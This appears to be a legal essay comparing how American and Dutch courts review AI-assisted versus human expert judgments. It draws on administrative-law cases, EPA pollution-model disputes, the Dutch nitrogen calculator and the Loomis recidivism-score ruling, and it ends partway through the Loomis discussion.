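# Whether Courts Scrutinize AI-Assisted Expert Judgments More or Less Than Human Ones

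## How courts review expert judgment, and what AI changes

Judges regularly review expert judgments that they could not have made themselves. A federal agency estimates how many deaths a safety device will prevent, or a psychologist predicts whether a defendant will offend again, and someone harmed by the decision challenges it in court. Over the past century, American courts have developed rules for such cases, most of which allow for some expert error. Experts now often use a formula, a statistical model or an AI system. Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether this makes judges more suspicious of the result, less suspicious, or neither.

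An AI-assisted judgment is a decision or opinion for which a person or public body is responsible and to which an AI tool contributed. Scrutiny is how closely a court examines a judgment. Deference is a court's practice of accepting another body's judgment unless it is unreasonable, even if the court might have decided otherwise. Finding out whether AI changes scrutiny requires a human comparator, meaning how courts treat the same kind of judgment when people make it without AI. The comparison matters because a court that strikes down a decision based on an algorithm might well have struck down the same decision if a civil servant had made it without one.

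### A prediction about seatbelts

A dispute from the early 1980s that did not involve AI shows how courts treat a prediction they cannot check. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", meaning either airbags or seatbelts that close around the passenger automatically. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It withdrew the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion, and insurance companies sued.

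Judges have no special knowledge of drivers' habits, such as how many will leave an automatic seat belt attached. Surveys of people whose cars already had automatic belts found more than double the usual rate of use. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that reading of the surveys, writing that a court should be "most hesitant to intrude" on the question of how far a field study generalizes.

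The Court nevertheless ruled against the agency. NHTSA still considered airbags effective but had never discussed simply requiring them. It had also overlooked that inertia favors the use of automatic belts, which keep working until someone detaches them, whereas people must fasten manual belts on every trip. The Court sent the matter back for the agency to reconsider, without deciding how many people would wear the belts.

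In *State Farm*, all nine justices agreed about the airbags but split five to four on the seat belts, with the dissenters finding the agency's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. Judges who apply the same test to the same documents can therefore disagree about how much explanation is enough, even when humans did all the reasoning. To show that courts treat AI differently, researchers have to find an effect larger than this ordinary disagreement.

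### How expert judgments reach a court

The insurers asked a court to set aside an agency's action, which is the most common way to challenge a government decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 generally allows people harmed by a federal agency's action to do this once the action is final. Someone whom the government deprives of liberty or property, for instance by imprisonment or by cutting off a benefit, can claim a violation of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Due process binds the states as well as the federal government, so it is important for tools that state agencies and state courts use. In ordinary lawsuits and prosecutions, the parties hire their own experts, and one side may ask the judge to keep the other side's expert from testifying.

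Judges look at different things depending on how an expert judgment comes before them. They look mainly at the agency's reasons in agency review, at the person's chance to contest the decision in a due process case, and at the reliability of the method with expert witnesses. An AI tool might do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Reasons, records and trust in agency cases

The insurers invoked the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test, under which a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Judges still use the interpretation of those words that the Court gave in *State Farm*. A court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, but the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An action normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress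 did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs against the evidence, or reached a result so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it.

Only that last ground directly concerns whether the agency's answer is believable, and the bar is very high. The others concern how the agency reached it. An agency may act on thin evidence if it explains what evidence exists and why it chose not to wait for more, but it may not simply cite "substantial uncertainty." This is fairly good news for a judgment that rests on a model, since a wide margin of error does not by itself rule it out. The explanation is more likely to be the weak point.

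*Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) gives two main reasons for courts to defer to agencies. First, agencies answer to elected officials and judges do not, so policy choices belong with the agencies. Second, agencies know more about technical subjects, and a court that gets the science wrong damages its own standing. The Supreme Court has asked for still more deference when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Both reasons usually apply to human decisions, but a good AI model may add technical skill to a decision without adding public accountability. How much deference an AI-assisted judgment deserves therefore depends partly on which reason a judge takes more seriously.

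Courts also judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates US securities markets, had approved a utility holding company's reorganization on the condition that managers surrender, at cost plus interest, the preferred shares they had bought while the plans were under review. It found no fraud and based the condition on trust-law principles drawn from earlier court decisions, but the justices held that those decisions did not support it. Before the Court, the Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. That experience might have justified the rule, but the justices would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it issued the order.

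Bolinder (2026) recounts in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that *Chenery* came back to the Court in 1947, with the Commission now resting its action on its own administrative powers, and this time the justices upheld it. The *Chenery* rule therefore concerns who does the reasoning and when.

More recently, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to officials as well as to their lawyers. The department had ended a program that protected from deportation people who came to the United States as children. Nine months later, a new secretary offered further reasons. The Court refused to consider any that were not in the original memorandum, since "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". It reasoned that if agencies could add reasons later, the public could not respond to them in time, and courts would have to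 review a justification that kept changing. By the same logic, an agency that cannot explain why it followed a model's output should not be able to hire a statistician to supply the reasons after it is sued.

To find out an agency's reasons, a court looks at the administrative record, meaning the material that was before the agency when it decided. In *Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute about a highway through a city park, the U.S. Supreme Court required review of the full record that was before the Secretary of Transportation. If that record did not show which factors he had considered, the trial court could require some explanation. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), about a federal official who had refused to charter a bank, the Court called the existing record the "focal point for judicial review" and ruled out a fresh hearing in court. Judges were confined to that record, with testimony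 to explain the official's reasons more fully if necessary.

The boundaries of the record are reasonably clear for a paper file but not for software. A model's output was plainly before the agency if an official read it. It is much harder to settle whether the code, the data engineers used to build the model, or the instructions an employee typed into a chatbot were also before the agency. A challenger who cannot get these things into the record may have no way to attack them.

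Challengers also face the presumption of regularity, the starting assumption that officials did their duty properly. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains that courts presume that an agency followed the process it describes, that its record is complete and that its stated reasons are its real ones, but not that its decision was reasonable or lawful. As long as the presumption holds, challengers get no discovery, so they cannot demand documents or question officials under oath. To overcome it, they need clear evidence, such as public statements that contradict the official explanation, an unusually fast process, or the resignation of career staff in protest. If they succeed, a court may order the agency to complete its record or allow depositions.

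The presumption of regularity is an imprecise doctrine. Gavoor and Platt call it "elastic" in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022) and observe that courts rarely, if ever, explain how they use it. The presumption matters considerably for AI because a court that presumes an official weighed the evidence will not normally ask whether she read the file or accepted a program's recommendation within seconds.

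The presumption of regularity has weakened since January 2025, for reasons that have little to do with software. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a running count by a legal commentary site, listed 68 cases by November 20, 2025 in which courts found arbitrary and capricious conduct, and over 60 in which they distrusted the government's information. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned the president's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* treats the opinion as a signal that lower courts may look for pretext. The opinion can also be read more narrowly, as only setting a high threshold for removing a Federal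 Reserve governor.

When a federal agency loses a case about an AI-assisted decision in 2025 or 2026, the court may have doubted the tool, or it may have doubted the administration and would have had the same doubts about a purely human decision. This complicates any comparison between AI and human decisions.

### What *Loper Bright* ended

American courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, but they still defer on other kinds of questions. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still draw on the agency's view to the extent they find it persuasive, and it can be especially informative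 where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

The majority did not change how courts review agency decisions on facts and policy. It pointed out that the APA does "mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential" but gives no such instruction for questions of law. A year later, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Court faulted an appeals court for showing too little deference to a federal board's environmental review. The vote was eight to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one.

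Bolinder argues from these cases that courts should strictly separate two questions. They should be demanding about whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims, and very lenient about whether the agency used that power sensibly. His history of the test supports the lenient half, although the result in *State Farm* suggests that leniency has limits when an agency skips an obvious alternative. Courts give no deference to an agency's reading of a statute, whether it comes from a language model or a human lawyer. They still review an agency's risk estimates deferentially when it uses a model, so the choice of tool could make a difference there.

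### Fair procedure and expert witnesses

The basic test for due process comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had received disability benefits until officials, relying on medical reports and a questionnaire, concluded that he could work again. He argued that they owed him a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. It held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because disability decisions rest largely on standard reports by physicians, which the justices thought less prone to error than judgments about a witness's honesty.

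That reasoning could support or weaken the case for using a tool. If a score is as routine and unbiased as the Court took medical reports to be, the risk of error looks low and the state needs to add little. If nobody outside the vendor can check the score, the person has nothing to argue with at a hearing, and disclosure becomes a valuable safeguard. Unlike arbitrary-and-capricious review, the *Mathews* test makes the likelihood of error an explicit factor, so evidence about how often the tool is wrong is relevant.

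Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the *Daubert* decision of 1993, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony is reliable. An expert who relies on AI therefore gets no equivalent of the presumption of regularity that agencies receive.

### Three tools that the cases mix up

Courts and commentators use the word "algorithm" for quite different things. The simplest is a fixed formula or score, where someone decides in advance which facts count and how many points each is worth, and the total gives a number or category. Risk scores, which use data on similar people to estimate how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend, often take this form. Anyone with the scoresheet can redo the sum by hand and catch a wrong entry. If the person affected can't, the reason is usually secrecy.

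A trained machine-learning model is harder to follow than a formula. Its developers run a procedure that adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of past examples, rather than choosing those numbers themselves. Even if they disclose the code and everything else about the model, and measure how often it errs on new cases, they may be unable to explain why a particular applicant got a particular result. The line between formulas and trained models is blurry, because statisticians often derive a scoresheet from data and then freeze it. Still, several of the best-known rulings on "AI" concern tools closer to formulas, and those rulings may not apply to systems whose own developers cannot trace a result.

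A language model is also a trained model, but it produces text, including text in the form of reasons. This matters in administrative law because courts review an agency's reasons. An official may reach a decision and ask the model to write it up, or may ask the model for both the decision and the justification. Either way, the text can be fluent and cite the relevant factors without reflecting anything a person considered. If the official adopts the text when she acts, it satisfies the timing rule of *Chenery* on its face. A challenger would then have to argue that the stated reasons were not the agency's real ones, an inquiry that the presumption of regularity discourages.

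### What more or less scrutiny would look like

Scrutiny has at least three parts that an observer can measure, and a court may raise one of them without touching the others.

Tolerance of error is how wrong a judgment may be before a court rejects it. Courts tolerate a lot of error in human judgments, as NHTSA's treatment of the surveys shows. It is hard to compare this with their tolerance for error in tools, because a model usually has a measured error rate and an official almost never does. A tool that errs in one case out of five may look worse than a caseworker who errs in one out of three but has never been tested.

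Required disclosure covers what the other side and the judge get to see. An agency must reveal the essential facts behind its decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), and support its conclusions with evidence. Kranz notes that it need not reveal its internal deliberations. When an AI tool is involved, the judge or the other side could also ask for its weights, training data, test results and typed instructions. A judge who orders all of this may be demanding more than she would of a person, or only the equivalent of an ordinary explanation.

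Required human involvement means what a responsible person must do before a decision counts as theirs. Courts already let officials who sign large regulations rely on staff to read and digest thousands of comments. So the fair question about an AI tool is whether judges require the official to read, check or overrule its output more than they would for a subordinate's memorandum.

### Four predictions

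One prediction is that courts will scrutinize AI-assisted judgments less than human ones. Judges tend to defer on matters they cannot evaluate, and a number from a computer can look more objective than an official's impression. Judges may also miss errors in a model that they would notice in a person's reasoning.

The opposite prediction is that courts will scrutinize AI-assisted judgments more closely. On this view, because a machine cannot take an oath, has no professional reputation and cannot answer questions in the witness box, judges will want proof that it is accurate and that a person actually made the decision. They will ask for code and test results, although they have never asked officials to document how their own minds work.

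Others expect no real difference in how courts review AI-assisted and human judgments. The tests for reasons, records and fair procedure do not depend on the tool used, and judges have long applied them to spreadsheets, statistical studies and staff memoranda. They therefore expect an agency that explains itself badly to lose whether or not it used AI.

The remaining prediction is that scrutiny will depend on how people used the tool. Judges would be lenient when software informed a decision, and strict when it effectively made the decision, when nobody could override it, or when the person affected could not contest the result. Courts could then uphold one office's use of a program and reject another office's use of the same program.

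## Pollution models reviewed by American and Dutch courts

Federal agencies have used computer models to justify pollution limits since at least the 1970s, and opponents of the limits have challenged the models in court for almost as long. These disputes are the closest long-running parallel to disputes about AI. Agency staff put data into a program and get a number that no judge could have calculated, and a company or a whole state has to comply with the resulting limit.

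### The "most deferential" remark

The sentence lawyers quote most often about such predictions comes from a case on nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had told its licensing staff to assume that permanently stored waste would never leak into the environment, though nobody had yet built a permanent store. As Elliott (2021) recounts in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, the Commission relied at first on the testimony of a single employee, whose job was to find a long-term solution. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the assumption. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the Commission twice, and the Supreme Court reversed both rulings.

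In the second reversal, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a unanimous Court that the Commission was making predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science, and that in such cases "a reviewing court must generally be at its most deferential." Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, explains that the justices knew the assumption was "surrounded with uncertainty". They upheld it because the Commission had described the uncertainty and Congress had left the policy choice to the Commission. The ruling is compatible with *State Farm*, which the same justices decided that year, because the Commission, unlike the highway safety agency, had explained its choice.

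Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), thinks the remark did not even fit the case. Scientists had understood the dangers of radiation for decades. The open question was whether engineers could build something to contain waste for 10,000 years, and the country still had no permanent storage site when he wrote. Lower courts still turned the remark into a doctrine. He found judges citing it in cases about water permits, state air-quality plans and a widow's claim for survivor benefits.

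In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA limits on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, which the Sierra Club considered too lax and electric utilities too strict. EPA had forecast the effects with an econometric model, a computer simulation of how utilities would respond to costs and rules. The court upheld the limits but named some safeguards for this kind of analysis. The agency must expose its assumptions and data to public comment and admit uncertainty, and the agency, not the computer, remains ultimately responsible for the policy decision.

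Two years later the same court held that EPA has "undoubted power to use predictive models", provided that it explains its assumptions and methods and fully defends the model if someone challenges it. In 1998 the court called statistics a "technical wilderness" in which judges should seek little more than a general understanding. It said it would reject a model only if the model bore "no rational relationship" to the data, and described this approach as "an extreme degree of deference".

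### Two estimates of one cancer risk

In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit applied these rules to a model that challengers attacked at nearly every step. Manufacturers use ethylene oxide, a gas, to make antifreeze, plastics and adhesives. In 2020 EPA tightened emission limits for certain chemical plants after concluding that people living nearby faced a maximum lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally considers acceptable. That conclusion relied on an estimate of how much cancer a given exposure to ethylene oxide causes. EPA staff had spent eighteen years on the estimate, with two rounds of public comment and peer review by the agency's Science Advisory Board. Huntsman, a chemical manufacturer, and two trade associations sued.

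EPA built the estimate in four steps:

1. Staff chose the data, a federal study of workers who had been exposed to the gas while sterilizing products.
2. They fitted several curves to the individual workers' records, each relating exposure to cancer.
3. They picked a curve. Two statistical measures told them how well each one fitted overall. They then plotted the curves against averages for groups of workers to see which followed the data best at low exposures, because the law protects the general public and not only people in factories.
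4. They used the chosen curve to calculate the risk at the low levels that neighbors of the plants breathe.

The winning curve consisted of two straight lines joined at a "knot", steep at low exposures and flatter at high ones. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) proposed a single line with a constant shallow slope. Its risk estimate was about 3,000 times lower than EPA's, which would have put the risk from the gas far below EPA's limit.

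The three judges called themselves "nonstatisticians". They said they would examine each step of the analysis, but only to ask whether EPA had "departed from a rational course", not whether they would have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

The companies first challenged the data. The study followed workers from 1938 to 1986 but had few direct measurements of exposure from before 1978, so the researchers had estimated the earlier levels with their own statistical model. The Science Advisory Board had called some of these estimates "unlikely" and "surprising", but it had also endorsed the data set, and EPA had explained the odd values. The companies then pointed to a 2019 study that cast doubt on the early exposure levels. EPA had rejected that study partly because it did not document its method well enough for anyone to evaluate how its model was derived, and the court accepted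 this. An agency may therefore refuse to rely on somebody else's model because nobody can check it. Challengers could cite that passage against an agency that relies on an uncheckable model itself.

Next the companies accused EPA of "simply eyeballing" the graphs. The judges answered that staff had also used the two calculated measures, and that the Board's advice and EPA's own guidance both supported a visual check. The companies also argued that EPA should have counted the knot as an extra estimated quantity when calculating how well the curve fitted. EPA had explained why it did not, and added that counting the knot would not have changed the choice. The court observed that some modelers might have counted it, but that this did not make EPA's method unreasonable.

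Texas also ran what it called a "reality check", applying EPA's curve to the workers in the study. The curve predicted significantly more deaths from lymphoid cancer than had occurred. EPA replied that workers are healthier than the general population and so have lower death rates, and that Texas had corrected for this by 15 to 16% when the data called for 22 to 28%. The companies never addressed those percentages in their briefs, and the court found EPA's explanation adequate. In its *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Supp. of Petitioners* (2024), TCEQ, the state regulator, argued that its assessment predicted cancer accurately, that EPA had made a mathematical error, and that the other tests of accuracy were inconclusive when properly calculated.

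The judges did follow some of the mathematics. Texas had redrawn one of EPA's graphs, moving its line upward so that it seemed to fit the data. EPA pointed out that the moved line implied that a person with no additional exposure would have double the cancer risk, and the court agreed that this could not be correct.

EPA won because it had responded in writing to every issue the companies could show they had raised during the rulemaking. Texas finished its model too late for the original comment period, so EPA reopened the matter, invited comments on the model and explained why it rejected it. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the Texas approach "may have advantages" but upheld the rule without deciding which of the two numbers, which differed by a factor of 3,000, was more accurate.

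The court tolerated a great deal of error but demanded substantial explanation. The companies' lawyers also contributed to the result by leaving several of EPA's answers unchallenged or responding to them too late.

### Models that lost

The D.C. Circuit had been less patient in *Appalachian Power Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001). EPA wanted to limit nitrogen oxides, which come from burning fuel, drift across state lines and help form ozone. It gave each state an emissions budget for 2007, which meant forecasting how much fuel the state's power plants would burn that year. Staff took actual fuel use in 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, and applied a growth rate from the Integrated Planning Model, a computer simulation of the power industry. The model's growth rates were for 2001 to 2010, but staff applied them to 1996 to 2007.

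Several states complained that their own forecasts showed faster growth, but they lost. The court held that EPA could prefer one consistent method for every state, and wrote that although the states might be correct, "they have not proved their case". Industry challengers did better with the much simpler argument that power plants in Michigan and West Virginia had already burned more fuel in 1998 than EPA forecast for 2007, so the forecast implied years of unexplained decline.

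EPA replied that plants could buy extra emission allowances, that fuel use varies from year to year, and that the discrepancies would probably disappear across a whole region. The judges rejected all three arguments because allowances cost money, ordinary yearly variation could not explain a 2007 figure well below the one for 1998, and EPA had set the budgets state by state. They also noted that EPA had used one set of growth rates for the budgets and another for estimating costs, without properly explaining why. EPA said its choice was reasonable. The court conceded that it might be, but wrote that "simply to state such a claim does not make it so" and sent the growth rates back to the agency.

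EPA kept the same growth rates but explained them at greater length, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the explanation in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). EPA said that adding more years to the model would have taken time and money and forced simplifications elsewhere, that the two periods largely overlapped, and that historical records contained other multi-year declines in fuel use. The court found that EPA had wrongly added new documents to the file without inviting comment, but concluded that the mistake had probably made no difference. The better explanation does not fully account for the result, because the evidence against the forecast had weakened in the meantime. By 2001, fuel use in Michigan was 8.7% below the level forecast for 2007.

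In a 1994 case that Adler describes, EPA had used a general model of how gases spread to list the industrial chemical MDI as a high-risk air pollutant. MDI is a solid at the temperatures at which EPA assumed people would encounter it, and the D.C. Circuit found no rational relationship "between the model and the molecule". The court still did not require EPA to justify a general model afresh for each chemical.

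The judges in these two cases did not need to understand how the models worked to see that a 1998 figure was higher than a 2007 forecast, or that a solid is not a gas. Judges could check an AI model in the same way, by comparing its output with known facts, even if its inner workings were unknown. They would catch only obvious errors, though, and only if a challenger had the relevant facts.

### Critics of heightened deference

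In *Seven County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court restated its support for deference to agency forecasts. It said courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail an environmental review needs. It gave the greatest deference to agencies' "predictive or scientific judgments" about a project's effects, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025). A model's pollution forecast is a predictive judgment of this kind.

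Many scholars dislike the doctrine. Emily Hammond Meazell, in a 2011 law review article that popularized the name "super deference", argued that generalist judges help by making agencies explain their science in terms that Congress and the public can follow. She warned that agencies expecting leniency on science will overstate the role of science in their decisions and hide the policy choices that fill its gaps. She also observed that the extreme deference of the first years after *Baltimore Gas* had since moderated.

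Elliott wants the Supreme Court to reject the doctrine, which he calls "no look" review. He objects that it treats people as experts merely because they work for the government, and that it obliges courts to defer to an agency on scientific grounds even when the agency's own scientists disagreed with the decision. He argues that judges should instead ask for better reasons when the science is unsettled, because policy preferences then have more influence on the decision.

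Elliott's main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008), in which a widow sought compensation for her husband, who had died of cancer after radiation exposure at a federal facility. Her claim depended on whether the radiation had more likely than not caused the cancer, and a computer program calculated that it probably had not. She argued that the cancer was so rare that hardly anything else could have caused it. In Elliott's account, the appeals court cited *Baltimore Gas* and upheld the denial without analyzing her argument. He describes the program as an early use of "artificial intelligence", although it is probably closer to a fixed formula than to machine learning.

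Elliott concludes that some courts rubber-stamp decisions because computers made them. *Hayward* is weak evidence for that because the doctrine the court cited is about science, and judges have applied it just as readily to estimates that people made by hand. To show that the computer mattered, one would need a similar claim, assessed by a human expert, that a court examined more closely.

He also says that when he was at EPA between 1989 and 1991, the lawyer who wrote the published explanation of a rule was almost never in the room when the head of the agency decided. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the board that once allocated airline routes, called its published opinions "a work of fiction". Courts reviewed those documents as if they recorded the real reasoning. The objection that a language model's reasons may not match an official's thinking also applies to reasons written by people.

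Adler is more sympathetic to deference. Besides the usual argument that agencies have technical skill, he points out that they can update their views as evidence arrives and that Congress gave them the job. He notes that most scholars would consider "no look" an exaggeration, and the MDI case supports that view. His narrower objection is that courts should not defer in this way when an agency's action restricts a fundamental constitutional right or classifies people by a suspect category such as race, because the Constitution then requires the government to justify its action. Pollution models rarely raise that problem, but tools that sort individuals might.

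The Harvard program would keep the doctrine and make agencies earn it. It suggests that courts ask five questions:

- Does the decision really call for expertise, or is it a legal or policy choice presented as science?
- Does the agency still have the experts?
- Did it consult them?
- If it departed from their advice, did it have scientific reasons?
- Can an outsider trace how it reached its conclusion?

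Courts rarely ask whether an agency has the expertise it claims, because they presume that it does. The Harvard program thinks that presumption has become unsafe. EPA reported in July 2025 that departures and layoffs would cut its staff by more than 3,700, almost 23% of its January total. The program wants judges to use a sliding scale, deferring most to the most transparent and expert processes and perhaps not at all to those that only look scientific. It also proposes that agencies certify in the record what expertise they have and how they used it. No court has to follow this advice, but an agency that replaced departed scientists with an AI system would face an awkward question about its expertise, since the traditional case for deference assumes experienced staff.

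### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

Dutch judges have dealt with a pollution model differently. Farms, roads and factories give off nitrogen compounds that settle on protected nature areas and damage them, so projects that add nitrogen may need a permit. In 2015 the Dutch government introduced a national program that set aside room for new nitrogen deposits. Authorities used software called AERIUS to estimate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each protected site. Environmental groups challenged permits granted to livestock farms.

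The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, ruled on the software on May 17, 2017. It was concerned that the government had partly automated its decisions and that the people affected could not see which choices, data and assumptions had gone into the program. Because they could not check how the authorities had reached a decision, they were at a disadvantage in court against a government that could. The judges therefore required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time, on their own initiative and in a form accessible to outsiders. This was meant to let people contest a permit effectively and let judges test whether it was lawful.

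American law also makes agencies explain their models, but the full defense comes when somebody mounts a challenge, whereas the Dutch duty applies before anyone complains. The Council of State expressly linked the duty to automation, which gives some, limited support to the prediction that courts scrutinize software more closely than people. If a civil servant had calculated the nitrogen on paper, the neighbors could have read the calculation in the file, and the court may simply have been restoring that access.

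In 2019, after a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, the Council of State struck down the nitrogen program because the government had counted on future benefits from nature restoration that were too uncertain. The flaw was in the policy, and authorities kept using AERIUS. The Dutch Supreme Court had applied the black-box reasoning in 2018 to a municipality's automated model for valuing property for tax.

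The Council of State returned to the nitrogen calculations in 2021, in a dispute over a motorway extension. The minister had counted nitrogen from traffic only within five kilometers of the road, a limit that did not apply to other sources such as farms. The judges asked for a better justification. The government then adopted a single limit of 25 kilometers for all sources, and the court accepted it in 2023. EPA was also asked to justify its growth rates better, and it won approval for them later without changing them.

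### What a modern AI model would share

Agencies have begun to use machine learning in rulemaking, and a trained model may compare well with EPA's cancer curve in how it was tested. EPA judged its curve partly by how closely it fit the worker data used to produce it, while developers of trained models usually test them on data they have held back. An agency whose model did well on such a test could easily show a rational relationship between the model and the data, which is all that the D.C. Circuit's most lenient wording requires.

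Explaining a large trained model is harder. When the companies called the bend in EPA's curve biologically implausible, staff could reply that curves often flatten out for workplace carcinogens, and they could cite possible causes. Nobody can give that sort of reason for one bend in a large trained model. An agency might describe its training procedure and argue that this counts as its "methodology". A judge who only wants a good fit could accept that, but one who means to examine every step might not, because there is no humanly readable step between the input and the answer.

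Public comment depends on what outsiders can obtain. Texas could redraw EPA's graph and apply the agency's curve to the workers because the curve was two straight lines and the data came from a known study. Commenters could do the same with an AI model only if the agency released it or at least let them query a fixed version. With a commercial language model, the agency itself may not have the training data, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time a court hears the case. The 2019 exposure study failed because of a milder version of this problem.

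Whatever software it uses, an agency can always meet the responsibility condition by having qualified people check the output and decide for themselves. Courts already have precedents for this in cases about outside contractors. The Harvard program cites a D.C. Circuit ruling that let an agency use consultants because it had exercised independent judgment over their advice. It also cites a federal appeals court's warning that an agency abdicates its role when it "cedes near-total deference to private parties' estimates". An official who adopts a chatbot's estimate without checking it would be in much the same position as one who adopts a contractor's estimate unchecked.

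## Recidivism scores at sentencing

Defendants in American criminal courts often face a prediction that they cannot test the way Texas tested EPA's cancer curve. Before sentencing, a corrections officer usually writes a presentence report on the defendant's background. These reports increasingly include a recidivism score, which estimates the defendant's risk of reoffending. The leading ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (*Loomis*, 2016).

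### The score in Loomis's presentence report

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five counts connected to a drive-by shooting. They said he was the driver, but he said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

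Loomis's presentence report included results from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The Department of Corrections had cautioned in the same report that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecutor cited them as a reason for a tougher sentence.

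The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his record under supervision, and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge denied the request, saying he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. Loomis then argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using the scores had violated due process.

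### Why secrecy did not defeat the score

A defendant has a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information, which includes a chance to check what the judge has read about him. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how COMPAS weighed each factor. Loomis compared this to a 1977 death penalty case in which the judge relied partly on information that the defense lawyers never saw.

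The justices disagreed. Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, so the judge knew nothing about the scores that Loomis did not. The report listed 21 questions and his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

Checking the answers can catch a wrong entry but not a bad formula. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests, confirming that there had been 12 of them would not have helped Loomis. To judge the formula, the justices could only look at outside studies, which were mixed. New York's criminal justice agency had found the recidivism score satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted which of the state's inmates would reoffend. A 2010 California study found that the general recidivism score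 just reached the usual standard of 0.70 for predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but the violence score did not. ProPublica examined data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. Nobody had finished testing the tool on people in Wisconsin.

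The justices wrote that they were in no position to judge the reliability of this research. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for expert evidence at a trial, but the court did not consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The state therefore never had to prove that COMPAS worked. The same rule exempts a probation officer's opinion about a defendant. The secrecy of a formula had more effect in a later dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston.

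### Group data and gender

Loomis also argued that the judge had sentenced him for what similar people do rather than for what he had done. Northpointe tells users that its scores predict the behavior of groups, not individuals. According to the Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offense.

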